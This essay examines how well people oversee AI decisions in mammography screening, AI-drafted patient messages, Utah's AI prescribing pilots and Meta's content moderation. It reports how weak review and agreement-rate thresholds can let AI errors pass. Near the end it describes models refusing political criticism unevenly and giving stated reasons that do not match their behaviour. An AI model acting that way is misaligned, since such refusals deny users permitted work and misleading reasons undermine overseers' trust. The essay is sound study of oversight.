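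People shift in this direction even when nobody tells them how common cancer is. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston hospital, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one sitting, where half the scans had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be chance.

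The two conditions differed in their share of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. Ordinary volunteers in laboratory searches also miss more targets when targets are rarer. In one search described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did.

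The higher detection comes with more false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old Swedish scans, half from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. The original radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. New readers, who read this cancer-rich set without being told the proportion of cancers, caught 81% but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Narrowing a reviewer's queue to suspicious cases can therefore make the reviewer more watchful but also more prone to false alarms.

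Lång and colleagues used this effect on purpose in MASAI. They hoped that seeing a low score would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms, and that seeing a high one would lead them to miss fewer cancers. The trial's results are consistent with that hope, but they don't isolate the score's influence. The same effect could do harm if the AI gave a low score to a scan with a visible cancer, because the only radiologist reading it would expect to find nothing.

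### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what radiologists do when an AI is wrong. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

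The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

The fall from 80% to 20% overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have with no AI, because correct suggestions presumably helped them reach 80%. The AI was simulated, with an error rate of 30% in the main set. A more accurate system would mislead readers less often overall, but they might trust it more and so correct a smaller share of its errors.

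Inexperienced readers were also easily swayed in other experiments, but results differ on whether experience protects people. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, with no images. When the AI's estimate of the cancer risk was wrong, the accuracy of junior trainees' recommendations fell from 77% to 45%, while that of senior trainees fell only from 91% to 89%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63%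 of the time in both conditions. All of these experiments are small, and none put a real patient at risk.

Following an AI can also move a reader's threshold without making their judgement worse overall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their readers go through the cancer-rich list again six weeks later, this time with the verdicts of an AI tuned for ordinary screening. The readers correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, but caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found 16 they had previously missed. In effect, the AI moved their threshold back towards that of a normal screening clinic. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many healthy women one is willing to recall to find one more cancer.

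### Second readers who trust an AI less than a colleague

Second readers do not always defer to the first reader. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI, and the second reader saw the first reader's marks. In half the cases, chosen at random, the second reader also knew whether a radiologist or an AI had made them.

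Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI rather than a human. For example, a reader who corrected 40% of wrong human opinions would correct about 57% of wrong AI ones. Second readers also made more corrections when they knew who had read first (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they didn't).

Final accuracy was nevertheless lower when the AI read first, at 80.8%, than when a radiologist did, at 85.0%. The AI was about as good as the radiologists at spotting cancers but wrongly marked many more healthy breasts, so its accuracy was 74.0%, against an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. The second reader raised accuracy by nearly seven percentage points after the AI and by only half a point after a colleague. The correction rate was higher with the AI, but not by enough to make up for its additional errors.

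Most of these extra corrections removed false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. A reviewer can reject a false alarm by examining the marked spot, but has to search the whole image for a missed cancer because nothing marks it.

The scepticism also did some damage, because second readers dismissed 13 correct cancer marks from the AI and none from a human colleague. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of machines can't be the full explanation. The AI's marks may have looked less convincing, or fallen on subtler cancers. Distrust may not fully explain the doubled odds either, because some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those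 over benign lumps.

### What the reader knows about the patient

None of these studies showed radiologists the same scans with and without the patient's history or earlier images while keeping everything else constant, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of missing context.

The best evidence comes from the symptoms women reported. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were due to something the woman had reported, such as a lump. In the trial's first report, symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among scans the AI scored 1 to 9, but only 11 of the 416 among those it scored 10. So information from outside the image mattered more for scans the AI rated as lower risk. A radiologist who saw only the image would have had no reason to make those recalls, although Lång and colleagues do not report how many of the women had cancer.

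Earlier mammograms probably help prevent false alarms, since a shadow that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. Sossavi and colleagues did not show their readers any earlier mammograms, and think that with them the readers would probably have flagged fewer healthy women. The readers in the cancer-rich experiment also lacked earlier images and patient histories, and they too raised many false alarms. But the share of cancers in their list had also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in false alarms came from the missing information.

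The wrong ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are evidence of deference, because the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and their answers still depended heavily on the suggestion beside it. The trainees who followed wrong risk estimates also had the full written case. A longer patient history might have given these readers more grounds for disagreeing, but hiding the suggestion until they had answered would have been a more direct remedy. The effects of changing the share of cancers do involve context, but that context is the base rate, not information in the patient's file.

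Radiologists who read fewer scans in MASAI or ScreenTrustCAD still saw whole cases, so they could compare one breast with the other and act on a lump the woman had mentioned. The trials' good results are therefore a reason to divide work between cases, but they provide little evidence about dividing a single case. A closer example of that is the task in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, where four radiologists judged lesions cropped out of mammograms, with no clinical information about the patients. However, that experiment tested whether explaining an AI's output improves radiologists' judgement, not what they lose by seeing only the crop.

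## Doctors approving AI-drafted replies to patients

The radiologists in the Swedish trials still examined the scans themselves. A doctor who answers patients' messages with AI help may have less to do, because the AI has already written a reply that needs only approval.

Patients send these messages through portals, the websites and apps that connect them to their clinic's records. Message numbers rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Doctors often answer the messages after hours, which is why many American health systems have begun using language models to draft replies.

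### What the model sees

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford Medicine in the summer of 2023. One model sorted each message as a general question or one about results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a draft from the message, the note from the last clinic visit, and some of the patient's data, such as age and allergies. The doctor saw the message and the draft inside the records system and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

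The prompt did not include notes from earlier visits. Doctors had to open those notes separately to read them, and the workflow that Garcia and colleagues describe did not require them to do so before sending a reply. The system skipped messages with attachments, so a message with a photo of a rash got no AI draft.

### The simulation by Biro and colleagues

In April 2025 Biro and colleagues published a test of whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated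 advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

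Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Editing is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked a reply, because a doctor can shorten a message or make its tone warmer without checking the diagnosis.

Neither account reports whether the doctors had the patients' records or opened them, so it is unclear whether they lacked context or had it and didn't look. The errors suggest that missing records were not the main problem. Spotting outdated vaccine advice requires knowing the current guidelines, which are not in a patient's chart. The signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis were presumably in the patients' messages, since the drafts were at fault for not recognising them. Medical Economics calls the child's signs "textbook", yet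 only five of the 20 doctors flagged that draft. Only the misspelled medicine might have required the chart to catch, if the misspelling could be mistaken for another drug.

So the result looks more like the radiologists' deference to wrong ratings than a lack of context. But Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors answering the same messages without drafts, and some doctors might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. The doctors may also have taken less care because no real patient was waiting.

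On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a larger share than in a real inbox. Hu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts to invented cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. If serious errors are no more common than that in practice, doctors may be even less alert to them.

### Doctors reject most drafts in real use

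Doctors at work seem much choosier than the doctors in the simulation. In the Stanford pilot, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. Primary care pharmacists used 44%, while primary care doctors and similar practitioners used 15%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4%. Hu and colleagues cite a live trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

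Biro's participants had been told to review drafts, while doctors with real inboxes can write their replies from scratch, and usually do. That is reassuring about the replies they write themselves, but less so about the replies that use a draft. Doctors presumably use the drafts that look right, and a friendly message about a stomach bug can look right even when it is wrong. These pilots measured clicks, edits and seconds, but the number of errors that reached patients would be a much better measure of oversight.

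The drafts save little time. Stanford's clinicians took about four and a half minutes to read and answer a message, with or without the drafts. In another live trial in the same review, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with drafts spent longer reading, sent longer replies and saved no time replying. NYU researchers found that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* says that reviewing and editing might cancel out the saving. The New York system also drafted answers to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to read.

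Clinicians may still like having the drafts. In a pilot at Stanford, their rating of the work's mental demands fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. But fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group.

### Drafts that answer where a doctor would ask

An analysis from Dartmouth suggests one reason why doctors discard so much. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected about 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians. They used most of the conversations for training, then had models draft replies to several hundred messages and compared the drafts with what clinicians had written. No doctor edited an AI draft in this study, because the hospital network does not allow the models to be used for live messages.

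Another model matched the two texts sentence by sentence and counted what a clinician would have had to add or delete. By this measure, the best models would have cut clinicians' editing by 25–26%. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have cut it by 24%, which means that much of the mismatch comes from differences between doctors rather than AI errors.

The drafts also differed from doctors' replies in content. The table shows the share of replies that contained each element, averaged over three small models, before and after the researchers trained them to write more like clinicians.

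| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medications | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The untrained models gave an assessment in most replies and almost never asked questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

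This kind of error is hard to see in a draft because advice about diet is reasonable in itself, and a doctor looking only for false statements will let it through. The deciding fact was not in the message and may not have been in the record, and the only way to get it was to ask the patient. The models in the table are far weaker than today's best, and training closed much of the gap, so newer systems may well ask more questions. The doctor still has to notice when a draft is missing a question it needed.

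### Composing and approving

To write a reply from scratch, a doctor has to decide what is going on, which usually means finding out what the patient takes, what the last tests showed and what the message leaves out. With a draft, the doctor can read it, find nothing objectionable and send it without looking anything up. The operators Bainbridge described were in a similar position when they could judge only whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable. If the model was given only the last clinic note, a doctor who skips the chart may have no more information about the patient than the model had.

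This explanation is plausible, but no study appears to test it directly. Such a study would give doctors the same messages with and without drafts, put some of the deciding facts in the chart, and record whether they opened the chart and whether their replies were safe. The records software already logs much of this data, and Garcia and colleagues used its audit logs to time their clinicians. Before seeing the draft, a third group could write one line about what they intended to tell the patient. If that group did as well as the doctors who wrote everything themselves, writing that line would be a remedy that takes little extra work.

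The nearest evidence is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, six radiation oncologists answered messages with and without AI drafts. Their replies were longer and more alike with drafts, as one would expect if they were adopting the AI's content. But in another experiment in Hu and colleagues' review, by Tailor and colleagues, replies that retina specialists produced with GPT-4's help scored higher for quality than those they wrote alone, and the specialists reported saving time. The questions were common ones invented for the experiment, so there was probably little to look up in any patient's record.

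Stanford's timings also don't show whether drafts stopped doctors from consulting the chart. If they did, the time between opening a message and starting a reply should have fallen, but it stayed at just under two minutes. However, clinicians used only a fifth of the drafts, and the time they spent reading the rest could have offset any time saved by skipping the chart.

Reviewing drafts can work well when the reviewer already has the context. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note has usually just seen the patient and knows roughly what it should contain, whereas a doctor opening a portal message may not have seen the patient for a year. Even in voice-made notes, though, omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Similarly,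 the second readers of mammograms removed false alarms more easily than they found missed cancers.

Fluent writing may make doctors still more likely to defer. Sánchez considers this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

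The risks are smaller than in a doctor's inbox because the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, using photos of the face and structured clinical data, and it does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

The first 100 approvals can reveal common mistakes but are a weak test for rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error in one patient in 100, the error has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in the first 100. If the physician catches a third of such errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, the chance of catching at least one is 28%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a less than 10% chance of occurring in the first 100.

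Agreement rates are also hard to interpret when the physician sees the AI's choice first. In another Utah pilot, where the company Legion has an AI renew prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions before it relaxes their review. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and physicians overrule a third of its errors and none of its correct decisions. They will agree with it 98.3% of the time, and it will pass. The state could guard against this by having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, at least in some cases, or by slipping in a few prescriptions known to be wrong.

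If the physician picks the weekly samples at random, they give a fair estimate of how often the AI errs across all its patients, which a reviewer who sees only the doubtful cases cannot get. They can also show whether the AI is getting worse. But the patients in the sample already have their prescriptions, and errors outside it stay uncorrected unless the physician finds a pattern and someone goes back through the other cases. Sampling also doesn't help if the physician works from the same photos and answers as the AI. If a patient left out an allergy, for example, the prescription will look right to the physician too.

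Utah's Medical Licensing Board has objected to a related pilot for similar reasons. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in April the board recommended suspending Doctronic's AI service, which helps renew prescriptions, because it considers that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that an assessment might, for example, find a lab result that calls for a different dose. In November a practitioner was still authorising every request in the pilot.

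Utah may soon define what counts as review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from 24 November that would require a clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. "Meaningful review" would not include checking a sample, checking afterwards, or review by a clinician who has too little time or information to judge the output. If the draft became law, the acne pilot would have meaningful review for its first 100 patients at most, and only if the photos and answers gave the physician enough information to judge each case.

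## Content moderation: judging a post without its conversation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Unlike a doctor, who can check a doubtful AI draft against the patient's chart, a moderator may have little more than the post itself, even when the conversation around it would settle the decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a well-documented example because the Oversight Board, an independent panel of experts, makes binding decisions on individual posts and publishes its reasons.

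### How a post reaches a reviewer

Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, scan posts on Meta's platforms and leave them up, take them down or send them to a person. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), machines now make most moderation decisions. Meta's classifiers assess how likely a post is to break a rule, how serious the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading.

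Classifiers' confidence thresholds determine which mistakes a person has a chance to catch. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily let its classifiers remove posts from the region with less confidence than usual, and they took down many that broke no rules. A person doesn't always review an appeal, either. Meta relied on a classifier score both to remove a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and to reject the user's appeal.

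Meta can also move cases from the software to people. In one of the Board's earliest cases, a classifier removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although "Breast Cancer" was written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software recognises such signals. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

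According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is sure they are harmless. Violations should therefore be more common among the posts that reviewers still see. Radiologists reading lists with a high proportion of cancer cases caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. Moderators may similarly catch more violations but wrongly flag more harmless posts.

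Some posts get no check unless a user complains. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a January decision to focus automatic searches on illegal and severe content and rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta says its enforcement mistakes in the US then fell by half, while the amount of content that broke its rules stayed largely unchanged for most types of problem.

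### What the reviewer sees

It is harder to establish what reviewers see on their screens, because the public evidence is indirect. For example, in an announcement about its newer AI systems, Meta (2026) describes a test in which an AI stopped an account takeover after noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says these changes "in isolation, look harmless to a person reviewing the account". This may mean that reviewers see such changes one at a time, or only that no single change looks suspicious.

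Reviewers can get some context from the person who wrote the post. On the Board's recommendation, Meta lets people who appeal a hate-speech removal indicate what they meant. It received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024, and eight in ten users did so. A third of those, almost two million people, said they were joking. That claim gives a reviewer a reason to look again, but the reviewer still needs the conversation to judge whether it is true.

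Other context may be on the author's profile. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. The author's profile said they were transphobic. Someone who saw only the picture and caption could probably have worked out the meaning, but the profile made it much harder to read the post as innocent.

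More context helps only if the rules let a reviewer use it. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board accepted that a strict reading of the bullying rule might justify the removal, but overturned the removal because Meta had not considered the wider context. A reviewer who had read the entire exchange might still have felt bound by the rule to remove the comment.

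### AI takes over more of the reviewing

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement wherever the AI consistently outperformed existing methods. It planned to rely less on outside contractors and keep people for the most complex and consequential decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The 90% in that headline seems to refer to work rather than staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to have AI handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year.

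In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta also reports that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation content as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But the company doesn't say what those teams could see. If the AI saw the whole account and the reviewers saw only one post, part of the difference would come from context, and giving the reviewers the same information would narrow it.

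The promise to keep human reviewers on account appeals also looks doubtful. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that users who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

### The same comments with and without the conversation

Several research teams have tested how much the surrounding conversation matters by having people label the same comments with and without it. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, did most of the labelling.

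In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of workers judge whether 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles were toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment being answered. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5%. Nine were labeled toxic only when workers saw the context, and four only when they didn't. "Great argument!" looks like praise until one reads the previous comment, which called someone "inherently stupid".

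The 5% figure understates the effect because so few of the comments were toxic. Workers who saw the context labelled 16 comments toxic, and workers who didn't see it labelled nine of those harmless. If the labels made with context were right, the workers without it missed more than half of the toxic comments, even though 95% of their labels were right.

On Twitter the effect mostly went the other way. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had workers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier messages in the thread. About three months later, they had workers from the same pool label the tweets alone. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw the thread. In one tweet, a user swears and says they are hanging up, which looks like an angry end to a phone call. The thread shows that it was a joke about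 a call another user was planning to make.

Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between workers' labels and the presence of swear words was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it.

Menini and colleagues also found that workers labeled fewer tweets abusive in longer threads. Context explains only part of this, because tweets from long threads drew fewer abusive labels even when workers saw them alone. But context had a larger effect in longer threads, cutting the number of abusive labels by 42% where there was one earlier tweet and by 56% where there were six or more.

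Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, collected toxicity labels for 10,000 online comments, both with and without the previous post. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of them. When raters saw the previous post, the share who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. This difference is weak evidence that context mostly makes comments look milder, because ten people rated each comment alone and only five rated it in context. Suppose one rater in 20 would call a comment toxic whether or not they saw the context. At least one of ten raters would do so about 40% of the time, but at least one of five only 23% of the time. The share would then fall more often than it rose even if context made no difference.

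The largest effect was on Reddit. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had workers label 6,846 comments as hate, neutral or counter-speech, which means replies that challenge hate. Some workers saw a comment alone, and others saw it with the previous comment. They write that judgements changed for most comments, but their figures imply about 38%. Counter-speech was the only category in which most judgements changed. Of the comments labelled counter-speech by workers who saw the previous comment, those who saw them alone labelled 55% neutral and 19% hate. A moderator working without context might therefore punish people for challenging hate.

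Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hateful words, so their sample probably resembles a moderation queue more than a random set of Wikipedia comments does. Another Reddit collection came from communities known for abuse, and trained annotators read the full thread before each comment. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) report in *Graphically Speaking* that these annotators marked context as critical in a third of the abusive cases. One abusive comment was just "No u", in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult.

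### Why the direction differs

The Wikipedia and Twitter results are fairly similar when comments that looked toxic out of context are separated from those that looked harmless. Without that separation, the results look contradictory. The Twitter figures in the lower half of the table are estimates based on the number of changed labels in a later analysis of the same tweets.

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
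|---|---|---|
| Looked toxic or abusive alone | 11 of 250 (4%) | 1,472 of 8,018 (18%) |
| Looked harmless alone | 239 | 6,546 |
| Looked toxic alone but harmless in context | 4 of 11 (36%) | about 870 of 1,472 (59%) |
| Looked harmless alone but toxic in context | 9 of 239 (4%) | about 200 of 6,546 (3%) |

In both studies, 3–4% of the comments that had looked harmless were judged harmful when read in context. The totals moved in opposite directions mainly because far more of the tweets had looked abusive at first, so more of them could be cleared. Context also cleared a larger share of those tweets than of the Wikipedia comments that had looked abusive, although the Wikipedia share is based on only 11 comments.

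The tone of the conversation matters too. That later analysis, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), covered all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. In a sample of these, most of the tweets that stopped looking toxic came from neutral conversations, where swearing was often just emphasis. Those that started to look toxic most often did so because the conversation was hostile.

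Some labels would have changed even without the context. One member of the team judged that the context was needed for 55% of the changed tweets, or about 7% of the full set. The same person judged that workers had made a mistake the first time on another 21%, and that 14% were unclear with or without the thread. In the remaining 10%, the thread had probably misled the workers, for example when they stopped counting an insult as toxic because the messages before it were mild. These are one person's judgements, but they are a reason not to treat every label made with context as correct.

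People may also ignore context when they have it. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who saw more of the earlier comments tended to ignore them completely. So they showed only the previous comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic, which workers could not answer without reading it. Yu and colleagues made workers wait a few seconds before moving on from the previous comment. Adding a "view thread" button to the reviewer's screen may help little unless reviewers have a reason to press it.

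### From changed judgements to missed errors

These experiments show that context changes people's judgements, but not that moderators without it miss more of an AI's errors, because the workers weren't checking an AI's decisions. The workers also followed short definitions of abuse, whereas moderators apply a platform's detailed rules. A direct test would have moderators check the same AI decisions, show the thread to a randomly chosen half of the moderators, and compare how often each group corrects the AI.

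One result from Xenos and colleagues indirectly supports the idea that isolated reviewers would miss more. They ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, on the comments in their dataset and treated the labels made with context as correct. The detector made larger errors on comments whose label depended more on context. Xenos and colleagues think this is probably because it was trained on labels from people who saw each comment alone.

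A reviewer who also sees only the comment would tend to make the same mistakes as this detector, and so would approve many of its errors. Showing the reviewer the thread would make the reviewer's mistakes less like the detector's.

Newer AI systems could have context that their human reviewers lack. A language model can read a whole thread, and Meta's account-protection system warned of an account takeover by combining a login, a password change and profile edits that each looked harmless alone. A reviewer who sees only a fragment may overturn a correct decision because nothing in that fragment supports it. To check Meta's warning, for example, a reviewer would need to see all three signals.

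### One cartoon and 215 appeals

A reviewer with enough context to judge a post may still not know what happened to other copies of it. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest with three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta translated its caption as "Baton and Kick". Facebook removed the post 16 months later, after three views and no complaints. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how the removal happened.

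Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have already judged. Software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash, looks for matches elsewhere on the platform and can remove them automatically. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations, so the software removed other people's copies as well.

Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image goes into this kind of bank. If two agreed here, they made the same mistake, possibly because both lacked the same information. The Board's account does not show what either of them saw.

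The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which bans inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Users appealed 215 removals of the image and won 210 of those appeals, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

The reviewers did very well on individual appeals, with a correction rate of 98%. But each successful appeal restored only one copy, so the mistake could be corrected 210 times while the bank entry that caused the removals stayed in place.

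A reviewer handling a single appeal had no obvious way to tell whether the removal was a one-off. Suppose that one appeal in five normally succeeds. Five successes in a row for the same image would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times, so anyone who saw the first five results together would have had good reason to check the bank. If those appeals went to five different reviewers, each would have seen only an ordinary mistake to fix.

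Separate handling was only part of the cause, because Meta had software that monitored appeals collectively. It sent engineers an alert about the cartoon around the time of the removal. A month later, nobody had reviewed the image again, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. The reviewers who knew the cartoon was harmless probably didn't know how often Meta had removed it, and judging the cartoon was apparently not the engineers' job.

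People who didn't appeal had to wait until the Board took the case, when Meta reversed the remaining removals and any penalties on the users' accounts. The total number of removals is still secret because Meta barred the Board from publishing it.

Meta's response in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that stops enforcement against a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, so that someone can review them again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. The circuit breaker seems the right remedy for this kind of error because it responds to a pattern of successful appeals without requiring each reviewer to notice it.

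Meta refused to publish how often its banks contain wrongly added images. It argued that figures for one part of the system could confuse people, since a later step may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case weakens that argument, because the later step reversed 210 of the wrong removals but did not fix what caused them.

### A pattern that no single answer reveals

Language models can have biases that are just as hard to spot in a single decision. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about more permissive ones.

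Some models' answers described a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but the same models then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. Anyone who read only the first answer could have believed that the policy applied to all leaders. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable explanation of its behaviour, so a moderator should be wary of relying on the reason an AI gives for a removal.

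The researchers tested what models would write, not which posts they would remove. A model may refuse to write a protest flyer but still leave one up when moderating. Since platforms now use language models to moderate, a similar comparison of removals would be worthwhile. A moderator who checks one removed post about one leader could not detect bias in how the model treats different leaders, however carefully they read the post.

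### Reasons to keep reviews narrow

If reviewers spent ten more seconds reading the conversation for each of the seven million hate-speech appeals in February 2024, they would need about 19,000 extra hours, roughly a month's work for 120 people. In the Wikipedia experiment, showing people the previous comment and the title changed only one label in 20. Reviewers might do more good by spending the time on more posts.

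Reviewers who see only the post might also make more consistent decisions, if they all apply the same rule to the same few words. The evidence for this is weak. In a larger set of Wikipedia comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that agreement between workers was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, where 1 is perfect, but they based both figures on only 123 texts. Workers who see less may also agree on the wrong answer, as they often did when a friendly tweet contained a swear word.

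Privacy is a stronger reason to show moderators only the post. To read a thread, a moderator has to read messages from people who haven't been accused of anything, and a profile or message history reveals even more about them. Platforms can reduce this intrusion without hiding the conversation. Yu and colleagues replaced usernames with placeholders, so workers could follow who was replying to whom without learning who they were.

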